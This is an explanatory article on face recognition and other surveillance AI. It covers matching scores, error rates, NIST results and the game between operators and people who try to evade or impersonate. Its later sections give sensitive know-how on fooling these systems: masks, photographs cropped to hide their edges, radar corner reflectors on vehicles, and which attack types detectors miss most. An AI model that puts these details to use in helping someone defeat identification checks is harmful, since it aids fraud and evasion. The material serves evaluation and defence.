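# Deceiving face recognition and other surveillance AI in military, intelligence and police use

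## How face recognition decides who someone is

Face recognition software works out from a photograph or a frame of video who a person is, or whether two images show the same person. Police forces, border agencies, armed forces and intelligence services use it alongside other machine vision, such as software that finds vehicles in aerial images, because they collect far more footage than their staff could watch. Most published accuracy figures come from tests on people who had no wish to fool the software, unlike a wanted man walking past a police camera or a traveller holding someone else's passport. The ways such people can fool it depend on how it gets from a picture to a name.

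### From picture to score

*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) describes the steps that nearly all current systems follow. Patrick Grother works at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government body that runs the best-known public tests of the technology. The software first finds the part of the image that contains a face (detection). It next turns and scales the face so that the eyes, nose and mouth fall in standard positions (alignment). A deep neural network then converts the aligned image into a list of numbers, called a face template or embedding.

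Developers train the network on large collections of labelled photographs, adjusting it until two pictures of one person give similar lists of numbers and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. No single number stands for the width of a nose or the colour of an eye. A template is useful only for comparison with other templates from the same algorithm, but it is still sensitive information. Liguori (2026) notes in *Benchmarking and Evaluation*, a summary of the conference session at which Grother spoke, that templates are invertible, meaning that someone who obtains one can work back towards an image of the face.

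To compare two templates, many systems use cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For templates *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖)

Here ‖*a*‖ is the length of *a*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Real templates usually hold hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose one photograph gives *a* = (2, 1, 2) and another gives *b* = (1, 2, 2). The top line is 2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2 = 8. Each template has length √9 = 3, so the similarity is 8/(3×3) = 8/9, or about 0.89.

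The system treats two templates as the same person if their score reaches a set threshold. These two photographs, which score 0.89, match at a threshold of 0.80 but not at 0.95. The system's owner chooses the threshold, and Grother describes that choice as a way of carrying out a policy.

Developers score similarity on different scales, some running from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns against reading these scores as probabilities, so a score of 0.89 does not mean an 89% chance that the match is right. Grother gives the example of two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2014 algorithm gave the pair a score of 2,521, which was worthless because 48% of pairs of different people scored at least as high. A 2025 algorithm from another company gave 0.4118, a score that fewer than one in two million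 pairs of different people would reach.

### Two tasks and two kinds of error

Verification compares a face with one claimed identity (1:1), as when a phone checks that its user is the owner or a gate checks a traveller against a passport. Identification searches for a face among many stored identities (1:N). A watchlist is a set of stored faces for which a surveillance system should raise an alert.

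Either task can go wrong in two directions. A false match occurs when images of two different people score at or above the threshold, and a false non-match when two images of the same person score below it. The false match rate and the false non-match rate are the shares of comparisons that end in each error. A search of a database has its own versions. Its false alarm rate is the share of searches for people who are *not* in the database that nevertheless return somebody, and its miss rate is the share of searches for people who *are* in it that fail to return them. (NIST's formal names are the false positive and false negative identification rates.)

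Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. An operator needs a better algorithm or better photographs to reduce false alarms without accepting more misses.

Some searches use no threshold. The software ranks the stored faces by similarity and shows the top few, perhaps eight, to a human reviewer, even when the right person is not in the database. Grother calls this investigation, as opposed to "lights out" identification, in which the system makes the identification without human review.

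### Why a larger database produces more false candidates

Each search of a database is a long run of one-to-one comparisons, and each comparison is another chance of a false match. If the false match rate is *f* and the database holds *N* people, the chance that a search for an absent person returns at least one false candidate is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ

which is close to *N* × *f* while that product is small. Grother applies this to a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and an algorithm set to a false match rate of one in a million. The chance of a false alarm for any one visitor is 500 in a million, or 1 in 2,000. If 10,000 people visit that day, the casino should expect five false alarms.

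Holding the false match rate at one in a million and changing only the size of the database gives the following, by the same formula:

| People in the database | Expected false candidates per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 500 | 0.0005 | 0.05% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 12,000,000 | 12 | more than 99.99% |

The usual remedy is to raise the threshold as the database grows. To keep false alarms to 0.3% of searches against 12 million people, the false match rate would have to fall to about one in four billion, and the stricter threshold would reject some correct matches. Grother notes that some algorithms hold their false alarm rate roughly constant as the database grows, so the formula does not fit every product.

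The false match rate varies between groups of people. For one 2023 algorithm at one fixed threshold, Grother shows a rate of about 1 in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 among Nigerian women over 65. The make-up of a database therefore matters as well as its size. In his worked example, a database holds 20,000 people from one group, with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, and 80,000 from another, with a rate of 1 in 10 million. No false matches occur between the groups. Searching for 1,000 people from each group who are not in the database produces 200 false alarms in the smaller group and 8 in the larger.

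### What current accuracy figures assume

NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation runs developers' algorithms on image collections that the developers never see. For identification, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that no more than 0.3% of searches for people who are not in the database return a false candidate. It then counts how often the algorithm misses people who are in the database. The September 2026 results included an algorithm from a new entrant, TrueSight Laboratories, according to the trade publication Biometric Update's *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*. The algorithm missed 0.05% of people in a database of about 640,000 and 0.06% in one of three million, but it was less accurate on NIST's largest databases.

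These very low error rates come from good photographs. A single algorithm's results across different kinds of images are more informative than the ranking of algorithms. In NIST's August results, as reported in Biometric Update's *Idemia PS face biometrics score high accuracy at scale in latest NIST*, the newest algorithm from the French company Idemia missed 0.13% of people when comparing visa photographs with border photographs. It missed 0.55% with webcam images against police mugshots, 4.74% with images from kiosks, and 7.50% with faces in profile. For frontal mugshots against 12 million people, the article gives both 0.05% and 1.11%. It doesn't explain the difference, though the higher figure goes with a stricter limit on false alarms, 0.1%.

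Verification shows a similar gap. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) reported a best false non-match rate of 0.14% when visa photographs were compared with border photographs. When one of the images came from a kiosk, the rate was 3.7% to 4% for most of the leading algorithms.

The visa-style pictures in NIST's tests come from a dedicated camera with an attendant present, and the subjects hold a uniform pose in good light without glasses. Border pictures are of medium quality and vary more in pose, cropping and exposure. NIST (2021) also reported removing images from its frontal test set that were mostly profile views, tattoos of faces, faces printed on T-shirts and photographs hanging on walls behind the subject, which lowered miss rates for every algorithm. Removing them is reasonable in a test of frontal recognition,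 but images from a street camera are not filtered this way.

Grother calls the conditions under which recognition should work the "capture envelope". It covers pose, lighting, expression, resolution, blur and anything that hides part of the face. In its narrow form, the head turns or nods no more than about 5 degrees from straight ahead. Recent algorithms can recognize faces well outside these limits. Grother put his own 2004 portrait into a database with 12 million other people and searched for it in 2026 with ten algorithms. They ranked it first, with a high score, when given photographs that included one with his head turned 90 degrees. A few photographs still failed, and for one of them the portrait wasn't among the top 50 candidates. A test on one person can't replace a benchmark, but it suggests that a turned head or a shadow protects people less than it once did.

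Poor images cause face recognition systems to match the wrong people as well as miss the right ones. When Grother compared faces shrunk to 32 by 24 pixels, pictures of different people received high similarity scores. A blurred face from a distant camera may therefore be matched to the wrong person.

Grother says a face search will succeed every time if the algorithm is recent and among the best, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, the image is within the capture envelope and nobody has manipulated it. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*, NIST closed its identification test to new submissions on 30 October 2026 and plans to reopen it on 30 November. It is making the test harder by adding images from a wider range of cameras, with more variation in quality and longer-term ageing.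 The people in these images are still not trying to deceive anyone, so the test will not cover manipulation.

### Where the software is in use, and what a match sets off

At a border gate, the traveller knows about the camera and usually wants the system to work. The gate compares the live face with the passport photograph and opens if they match. Otherwise, the traveller normally goes to an officer. Some departure gates use identification instead. Grother describes paperless boarding, in which cameras of many makes send faces to one shared matcher. NIST points out that a false match there can let a stowaway board. It can also put a traveller who has gone to the wrong gate on the wrong flight.

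Live police cameras film people who are mostly passing by and may not know the camera is there. The software compares each face with a watchlist and alerts officers when a score is above the threshold. The officers then decide whether to stop the person. The share of alerts that are correct depends partly on how often people on the watchlist walk past. A false match can lead officers to stop a bystander. Shops have also had false matches. Grother cites the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose system produced thousands of them, according to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

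Detectives search for a suspect without the suspect present, using an image from a crime scene, a phone or a social media account. The software returns a ranked list of candidates for a person to review. A match at this stage is a lead, which may be followed by an interview, further inquiries or an arrest. If the software misses the person in the image, they benefit whether or not they are guilty, because the inquiry may never reach them.

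Military and intelligence identification can take any of these forms. A soldier might check a detained person against a database, or an analyst might search for a face from a video. The subject may be far away and unaware of the camera. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, has a programme on long-range recognition called BRIAR. Liguori lists body shape and gait among the signals that researchers combine with the face. A match may contribute to a decision to detain someone, enter a building or strike a target, and mistakes in some of those decisions cannot be corrected afterwards.

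### Accidental and induced errors

All the error rates above measure accidental errors, in which the algorithm wrongly matches two strangers or misses a real match because of a bad photograph. Testers can estimate how often these errors happen by running many comparisons, and the estimate is a fair guide to future accidental errors if the people and cameras are similar.

An induced error is one that someone causes deliberately. The attacker chooses the face, the image or the moment, and can try again after a failure. A false match rate of one in a million means that one in a million comparisons between ordinary pairs of different people produces a match. An attacker wearing a good mask of a particular person may match that person more often than this.

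Impersonation means deceiving a system into taking the attacker for someone else. In Grother's terms, the attacker tries to maximise the similarity score against the victim's template. Pictures of a victim's face are easy to get from social media, corporate websites or a photograph taken in the street. If the attacker holds one up to the camera, the recogniser may correctly match the image to the victim. The system needs a separate check for fake faces to detect that the face in the image doesn't belong to the person standing there.

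Evasion means deceiving a system so that it fails to recognise the attacker, either by minimising the attacker's similarity to a template already in the database or by keeping the software from detecting a face. A stricter threshold makes impersonation harder but evasion easier, so an operator cannot defend against both by adjusting the threshold. An impersonator who gets through a gate leaves a record of a match that someone can later examine, but a successful evader on a live camera sets off no alert, so the operator has no particular reason to look.

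## Why people try to deceive surveillance systems

A man with an outstanding warrant cares whether a police camera recognises him, and an army cares whether a drone recognises its vehicles. Most people who walk past a police camera have no reason to care. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, complained that theories of law enforcement focused on how the state detects offences and largely ignored how offenders respond. In practice, he wrote, enforcement is "half a matter of what violators do to avoid getting caught". Accuracy tests for face recognition also mostly leave out people's attempts to avoid detection.

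The argument that this omission matters has four premises:

1. A detection has consequences that its target wants to avoid.
2. The target knows or suspects that the system is there.
3. At least one way of deceiving the system costs the target less than detection would.
4. The operator cannot notice the deception and correct for it quickly.

If all four hold, a surveillance system will be less accurate on the people its operator most wants to find than it was in tests on people who do not resist. How much less depends on how many of the people being sought resist and how well their methods work.

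### When deception is worth the trouble

Let *B* be what a person would give to avoid detection, *p*₀ the chance that the system detects them if they do nothing, *p*₁ the chance if they take measures, and *C* the cost of those measures in money, effort and risk. Deception pays when

*B* × (*p*₀ − *p*₁) > *C*

Suppose, with invented figures, that a disguise cuts the chance of detection from 0.9 to 0.3 and costs its wearer the equivalent of £500. It is worth only £180 (0.6 × £300) to someone who owes a £300 fine, so they would not wear it, but it is worth £30,000 to someone who would pay £50,000 to stay out of prison.

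Buying a better surveillance system can lead some people who did not bother with a disguise to start using one. If the old software detected undisguised people with probability 0.5 and disguised people with probability 0.3, a disguise reduced the risk of detection by 0.2. If the new software detects undisguised people with probability 0.9 but disguised people still with probability 0.3, the same disguise reduces the risk by 0.6, which makes it three times as valuable.

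Punishing the disguise itself may not change the decision much. If only people whom the system detects pay an extra penalty *S*, it adds *p*₁ × *S* to the average cost. An extra £5,000 penalty then costs the would-be prisoner £1,500 on average, against a gain of £30,000. *Should Detection Avoidance Be Criminalized?* (Logan, 2023) examines whether the law should penalise such measures at all. In Langlais's model in *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence*, more repressive policies can reduce arrests and may increase crime when public spending on detection and offenders' efforts to avoid it reinforce each other.

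Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 wanted people pass a camera. Sixty do nothing to avoid recognition, and the system catches each of them with probability 0.9. The other forty try to deceive it, and it catches each of them with probability 0.3. On average it catches 60 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.3 = 54 + 12 = 66 people, whereas a test on people who did not try to deceive it would have predicted 90. Of the 34 people it misses on average, 28 tried to deceive it.

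An operator who studied only the successful detections could reasonably but wrongly conclude that disguises are rare. Only 12 of the 66 people detected (18%) took measures to avoid recognition, compared with 40% of everyone on the list who walked past.

Other assumptions give smaller losses. The table shows how many of the 100 the system catches on average, assuming it still detects unprotected people at a rate of 0.9.

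| People who take measures | Measures cut detection to 0.8 | Measures cut detection to 0.6 | Measures cut detection to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89.5 | 88.5 | 87 |
| 20 | 88 | 84 | 78 |
| 40 | 86 | 78 | 66 |

If few people try to deceive a surveillance system, or their disguises work poorly, the ordinary accuracy figure is nearly right for the whole group but can still be badly wrong for the people trying to deceive it.

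### Where the argument is open to challenge

Police make arrests with live cameras, so some wanted people evidently take no effective precautions. They may not expect anyone to be looking for them, or may not plan that far ahead. Someone wanted for a violent offence can be careless, so the people who matter most to the police are not always those who try hardest to hide. This is a problem for the conclusion as well as for premise 1. A watchlist may also contain missing people, some of whom would be glad to be found. Premise 1 is most likely to hold where detection leads to prison, deportation or an air strike and the target has had time to prepare.

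Premise 2 fails if the operator can keep the system secret. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues of how an enemy might hide equipment from US military AI, assumes the enemy knows that the United States uses AI to process its surveillance feeds. That assumption is plausible for an enemy army but less so for a petty thief in a shopping street. Still, *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) rejects secrecy as a robust defence, since information about a classifier can leak and outsiders can often infer it from the classifier's decisions. Inference is harder with a watchlist camera, because a person who walks past in disguise and isn't stopped cannot tell whether the disguise worked, the camera was off or the officers were busy. But someone who merely suspects there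 are cameras nearby can cover their face without knowing anything about the software behind them.

The downside of deception in premise 3 is easy to underestimate, because a disguise that defeats the software may attract the attention of a nearby officer. A fugitive also has to evade detection repeatedly. If each pass by a camera carries an independent 0.3 chance of detection, the chance of at least one detection is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, after five passes and 97% after ten. Over a month of commuting, people who take measures against detection could be almost as likely to be detected as people who don't. But real passes are not independent, because a disguise that works against a camera one day will probably work against it the next. A fugitive can also choose another route. Premise 3 doesn't depend on technical skill, since Zhang and colleagues found that simpler concealment is often cheaper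 than an attack designed against the AI.

Operators can do more about premise 4 than about the others. Zhang and colleagues simulated metal corner reflectors, which show up as bright spots in radar images, on top of military vehicles. A recognition model's score for finding and naming the vehicles fell from 57% to 32%. After the researchers retrained the model on images with reflectors, it scored 56%. They estimated that developing a remedy takes days to weeks and that installing a software update takes hours.

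They gave no such figure for how long it would take to notice the attack. They wrote that this time varies widely and depends on luck, how often someone makes spot checks, and statistical alerts. In the retraining experiment, the researchers knew about the reflectors because they had put them there, but a police force would first have to discover the disguise.

### Classification as a game

Computer scientists have modelled the contest between operator and target as a game whose outcome depends a good deal on who moves first. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues worked mainly with spam filters but named surveillance and counter-terrorism among the fields with the same problem. The first player, Classifier, learns from untampered examples and assumes that nobody will tamper with later ones. The second player, Adversary, then looks for the easiest change that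 would make each malicious item pass as innocent, and makes it only if getting through is worth the effort. This is the decision rule above, for the case where the change is certain to work.

Classifier then moves again, using what it knows about how Adversary chooses. When an item looks innocent, Classifier identifies the malicious items that Adversary would have changed into it and adds their probability to the probability that the item is malicious.

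In one experiment, an attacker could add words to spam to get it past a filter. The attacker lost one point for each added word and gained 20 for each message that got through, so adding up to about 20 words was worthwhile. The filter used naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from each word as if the words were independent. It missed 94 of 481 unaltered spam messages but all 481 after the attacker changed them, so its detection rate fell from about 80% to zero. A version designed to account for the attacker's changes missed 93 and blocked no legitimate email.

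That recovery depends on the strong assumptions that each player knows the other's costs and gains, that Adversary knows the filter exactly, and that Adversary does not suspect Classifier of expecting tampering. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called the attacker's perfect knowledge unrealistic and instead studied how an attacker might learn about a classifier. When Dalvi and colleagues ran the word-adding game for many rounds, it never settled. The words Adversary added came to look like signs of spam, so Adversary dropped them. They then looked innocent again, and Adversary went back to using them.

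Hardt and colleagues also had the operator move first, but their operator expects a response. A player called Jury publishes a classifier and must stick to it. The other player, Contestant, sees the classifier and may change his attributes in exchange for a deduction from his payoff, the size of which both players know. Acceptance is worth 1 to him and rejection −1, so he changes them only if the deduction is less than 2. Jury wants to judge people correctly by their *original* attributes. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower makes the best reply.

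Their example is a school that admits children from homes with many books, because such children tend to do well. Parents who hear of the rule can buy books. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right cut-off is 100 books, each extra book costs a family 0.04, and a family will spend less than 2 to get in. A family will then buy at most 49 books. If the school publishes a cut-off of 149, families that began with 100 books will buy enough to reach it, but families that began with 99 will not. The school admits exactly the right children, but many qualified families have to buy books they don't need.

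Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to learn a nearly optimal classifier when costs are of this simple kind. For general costs, they proved that even getting close to the optimum is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still formulates the problem as a Stackelberg game and describes its global optimum as computationally intractable.

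A watchlist operator can respond to disguises by lowering the similarity threshold, much as the school could respond to gaming by raising its cut-off. If the disguise that a wanted person will tolerate takes 0.10 off their score, an operator who expects it can lower the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 and catch them again. The school could undo the gaming completely because it knew what a book cost and nothing else affected the count. A camera operator, however, knows only roughly how much disguise a wanted person will tolerate, and lowering the threshold causes more false alarms, so more bystanders are stopped.

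Which of these results applies depends on the order of moves. The operator moves last in Dalvi and colleagues' single-round game, while the target moves last in Hardt and colleagues' game. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) makes the general point that the relevant equilibrium depends on the order in which the players reveal information. A police force that installs software and leaves it in place is closer to Jury, the player that moves first in Hardt and colleagues' game. If the force can collect examples of current disguises and retrain the software, it can respond to them, and the people on its watchlist can then change their disguises again.

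Both models' predictions become less certain when the operator keeps the classifier secret. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Contestant responds to his own estimate of the classifier, and Jury may not know that estimate. The paper's results indicate that Jury can be misled by assuming that people will respond as if they knew the real classifier. Secrecy can therefore make it harder for the operator to predict how its targets will behave.

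### Attackers that research imagined

Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has optimised to make a machine-learning model err. By 2018, researchers had published many defences against them. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) examined the attackers that these defences were meant to stop. Well over fifty papers assumed much the same attacker, who receives a randomly chosen image that the model handles correctly and may change its pixels only slightly, often on the grounds that a human should not notice. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to obey this restriction and found no compelling example.

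Many papers gave the example of a self-driving car misreading a subtly altered stop sign. An attacker could get the same result by knocking the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. Gilmer and colleagues raised a similar objection to a well-known experiment in which printed glasses caused face recognition to mistake the wearer for someone else. They argued that an attacker at a guarded checkpoint would prefer a good prosthetic disguise that also fooled the guard.

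A more realistic case has been proposed, in which a group of people on a list of those banned from an area want to get any one member inside. Cameras search for their faces. Guards do not know the faces, but they make sure that everyone's face is visible and watch for odd behaviour. The group can choose who goes and what disguise to use, as long as the result looks like a real person with a mostly uncovered face. The disguised face need not resemble the person's own, because the guards have never seen it.

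This group might not need a disguise. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the model makes an ordinary error. If the cameras miss each banned person 5% of the time, and 20 of them try independently, the chance that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A defence against tiny pixel changes would raise that figure if it increased ordinary errors, as many of the defences Gilmer and colleagues reviewed did.

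An operator who knows that a system resists one kind of manipulation may still know little about how well it resists another. Gilmer and colleagues took the leading defended model for recognising handwritten digits and drew a line across each image at a random angle. They used no information about the model's internals and needed a median of six tries to fool it.

How much ordinary accuracy an operator should give up to resist attacks depends on how often attackers are present. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, warned that it is usually too optimistic to assume an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume one always is. In a comparison reproduced in the paper, one hardened model was worth its loss of ordinary accuracy only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

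Later work has mostly supported the criticism, although much of that work concerns other uses of AI. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks and found some that would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted, and others that academics had carried out without a clear idea of who else would. For network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients, the calculations of how each small change to an input would shift the model's output. This lack of evidence is less informative about surveillance cameras, because a successful evasion leaves little to find. It still suggests that operators should expect simple methods first.

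### Building a threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker wants and can do. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) recommends adding cost, because attackers and defenders both weigh it against the benefit. For surveillance, most of what matters is the attacker's goal, knowledge of the system, access to it, budget, and number of attempts available.

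Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry to see how often the attackers assumed in research papers could exist in practice. A white-box attack requires full knowledge of the target model, and only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders access to both the model and its inputs. A black-box attack does not require knowledge of the model's internals, and 34.6% allowed the conditions for one. More than a third allowed outsiders no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about another 16% set no limit. Most of the black-box attacks in the comparison needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, a range that 4.8% of respondents reported. The respondents worked at ordinary companies, a third of which had fewer than 50 employees, so the percentages do not carry over to police or military systems. But they show why access and queries need separate entries. An attacker with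 no access can still build an attack on a similar model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the real one.

The profiles below are inferences from what each kind of person stands to gain and can afford, rather than findings from case files.

| | Goal | Knowledge | Access | Budget | Tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster | Pass as any one of many customers | How such checks usually work | Controls the phone or computer that sends the image | Low per victim | Many |
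| Fugitive | Match nobody on the watchlist | Little | Own appearance only | Small | The first failure may be the last |
| Intelligence officer | Travel under a false name without matching older records | Good, through their own service | Similar software at home | Large | Few |
| Army | Hide vehicles or show false ones | Varies with its intelligence | Its own vehicles and ground | Large in total, limited per vehicle | Many, under repeated observation |
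| Protester | Stay unidentified on the day and afterwards | Little | Own appearance only | Very small | One appearance, which the operator can search again and again |

The fraudster is an impersonator, so the decision rule changes slightly. An attempt pays when the gain times the chance of success exceeds its cost. With a 1% chance of success, a prize of £1,000 and a cost of £2 a try, each attempt brings in £10 on average before costs. Two hundred independent attempts give an 87% chance of at least one success. The fraudster may therefore still get past a check that stops 99% of attacks unless the operator limits the number of tries or makes each one more expensive.

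A fugitive has to get past every camera and learns almost nothing from each success, so every additional camera adds to the risk of being caught. The nearest published case is the banned group in Gilmer and colleagues, but a lone fugitive cannot send somebody else. Few fugitives could carry out a white-box attack, and few would need to if changing their appearance or taking a different street were enough. The police would learn more about this threat by testing the system against ordinary disguises than against optimised pixel changes.

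An intelligence officer using a false name may have a passport with their own photograph in it. Verification will correctly match the officer to the photograph, but an identification search could link their face to an earlier visit or another name. The officer's service can rehearse with commercial software and spend heavily on a single journey, since a failure could also expose colleagues. There are too few such travellers to affect a system's average accuracy, even when catching them is important.

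Deception may be worth an army's effort even if it hides only half the vehicles or just makes the enemy waste missiles on decoys. The army can try several methods at once and see which vehicles survive. The enemy can look again from another angle or with another sensor, and have its own staff study what went wrong. Premise 4 is weaker in a long war than on a city street because both sides have repeated chances to adapt.

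A protester who hides from face recognition may not be wanted for anything. Dalvi and colleagues' model does not cover such a person, because only malicious items can change in it. In Hardt and colleagues' model, anybody may alter their attributes if the benefit is large enough. This fits a crowd of protesters better, since an officer cannot infer from a covered face that its owner is on a watchlist. Unlike most others who try to deceive surveillance, protesters also need methods that will defeat future algorithms, because photographs taken today can be analysed with later software.

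## Fake faces shown to the camera or fed in behind it

A person can deceive a face recogniser by changing what the camera sees, or by changing the picture after the camera has taken it. The first is called a presentation attack. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) uses the definition from the international standard ISO/IEC 30107, which covers any artefact or human characteristic that someone presents to the sensor "in a fashion intended to interfere with system policy". The attacker may hold up a printed photograph of the victim, play a video of them on a tablet, or wear a mask. The definition is also wide enough to include a pattern optimised against the recogniser, or clothing printed with faces. A traveller whose passport photograph blends two people (a morph) is a different case, because they show the camera their own unaltered face.

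Because a recogniser will match a good photograph of the victim, many systems run a second check, presentation attack detection (PAD), which decides whether an ordinary live face is in front of the camera. An impersonator has to pass both checks, so if a mask passes PAD one time in five and then matches the victim half the time, the attack works one time in ten. Someone evading a watchlist only has to avoid a match, unless the operator also runs PAD and acts on its warnings.

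### What gives a fake face away

Presentation attack detection (PAD) looks for ways in which paper, glass and silicone differ from a living face. A printed photograph loses fine skin texture, and the printer adds dots. Filming a screen often produces faint wavy bands, because the screen's grid of pixels interferes with the grid of the camera's sensor. Software can learn to detect these marks from examples, but they are fainter when the print is good, the camera is poor or the face is far away.

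Face recognition systems can detect flat fakes, such as photographs, by checking for depth. When a real head turns, the nose moves further across the image than the ears do, whereas all parts of a flat photograph shift together. Some devices measure depth directly by timing how long light takes to return from each part of the face. Checking depth alone will not expose a mask, because a mask is also three-dimensional. Near-infrared light, which is just outside the range people can see, helps with some masks because silicone and skin can reflect it differently. Near-infrared cameras also expose many screens, which emit little of this light and so look dark.

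Living faces also blink and change colour slightly with each heartbeat, though a thick mask hides the colour change. A system can also set a challenge and check the response. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, describes identity checks on phones that ask customers to perform facial actions or that change the colour of the screen. A recorded video fails unless it happens to contain the right response. If the system asks for three head movements, each chosen at random from four directions, a recording has a 1 in 64 chance of containing them in order. A person in a mask can still pass this check by turning their head when asked.

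Presentation attack detection (PAD) methods are active if they require a response from the person and passive if they only analyse the picture they receive. Software-only methods work from an ordinary image or video, while hardware methods add sensors or lights. A phone can combine all of these, because its maker controls the camera and its user is willing to cooperate. Police cannot ask passers-by to blink at a street camera, and the camera usually delivers only colour video. PAD on that video must be passive and software-only, which leaves it with the fewest cues.

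### How one threshold sets two error rates

PAD software gives each image a score for how likely it is to show an attack, and the operator picks a threshold *T* above which the system rejects it. (This is separate from the similarity threshold that decides whether two faces match.) Two error rates follow:

APCER(*T*) = attacks scoring below *T* ÷ all attacks

BPCER(*T*) = genuine presentations scoring *T* or more ÷ all genuine presentations

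The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) measures how often the system accepts a fake, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) measures how often it rejects an honest person.

Suppose ten genuine faces score 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.70, and ten attacks score 0.35, 0.50, 0.60, 0.65, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95. Each row of this table uses the same software with a different threshold.

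| Threshold | Attacks accepted (APCER) | Genuine faces rejected (BPCER) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.60 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.72 | 40% | 0% |

An APCER is of little use without the corresponding BPCER, so Ngan and colleagues report each rate with the other held at 1%. They suggest keeping BPCER low at automatic border gates, where nearly everyone is honest and delays are disruptive, and keeping APCER low for access to bank accounts, where a successful fraud is expensive.

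Because attacks are rare, operators face pressure to favour convenience. At a gate used by 100,000 people, ten of them attackers, a system with a BPCER of 1% and an APCER of 5% would turn away about 1,000 honest travellers and catch nine or ten attackers. Officers would see roughly 105 false alarms for each real one and might reasonably ask for a looser threshold.

Averages over different kinds of attack can also mislead. A system that stops all 900 paper photographs but misses 60 of 100 masks has an average APCER of 6%. An attacker who knows this will wear a mask, for which the APCER is 60%. Testers therefore calculate the rate separately for each type of attack.

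### The 2023 baseline

In January and February 2023, 45 developers sent NIST 82 prototype algorithms for its test. Ngan and colleagues ran them on about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 genuine presentations that the developers could not see. The attacks fell into nine types. NIST tested only passive, software-only methods, on colour pictures of cooperative people who faced the camera with a neutral expression. If an algorithm failed to process a picture, NIST treated the failure as suspicious and counted it as a detected attack.

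All 82 algorithms attempted to detect impersonation, and 27 also attempted to detect evasion. The table gives the share of attacks that the best algorithm missed in each task, on still images, with BPCER held at 1%. The best algorithm differs from row to row.

| Type of attack | Best result, impersonation | Best result, evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph on paper or screen, edges visible | 0% | 0.9% |
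| The same pictures, cropped to hide the edges | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask over the whole head | 0% | 5% |
| Protective face mask | not tested | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 13% |
| Undisclosed type 2 | not tested | 12% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 62% |
| Undisclosed type 5 | not tested | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 14% |
| Undisclosed type 9 | not tested | 5.2% |

The zero miss rate for silicone masks comes from 207 images. An algorithm with a true miss rate of about 1.4% would still have a one in twenty chance of missing none of them, so the algorithm tested may still miss a small share of masks. The result also comes from a single algorithm, made by the developer STCON, which missed 19% of type 4 attacks. Mei Ngan, the lead author, said in NIST's summary of the study that some developers' algorithms could catch two or three types "but none caught them all".

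Cropping the photographs showed that some algorithms had relied on what surrounded the face. One entry from the Spanish company Alice Biometrics missed no photograph attacks when the edges of the paper or tablet and the attacker's hands were visible. When NIST zoomed in to hide them, the entry fell out of the top ten, where the tenth-best algorithm missed 6% of attacks. It may have learned to recognise a hand holding a tablet at least as much as the look of a face on a screen. An attacker can exploit that by moving closer to the camera.

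Adding together the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms worked better than using the best single one for every type of impersonation and most types of evasion. Several algorithms also had lower error rates with video than with a single still from the same session. When set to miss 1% of attacks, an algorithm from Kasikorn Labs in Thailand rejected 19% of genuine people from stills and 2% from video. Video did not always help, and the comparison of impersonation attacks used only 79 videos.

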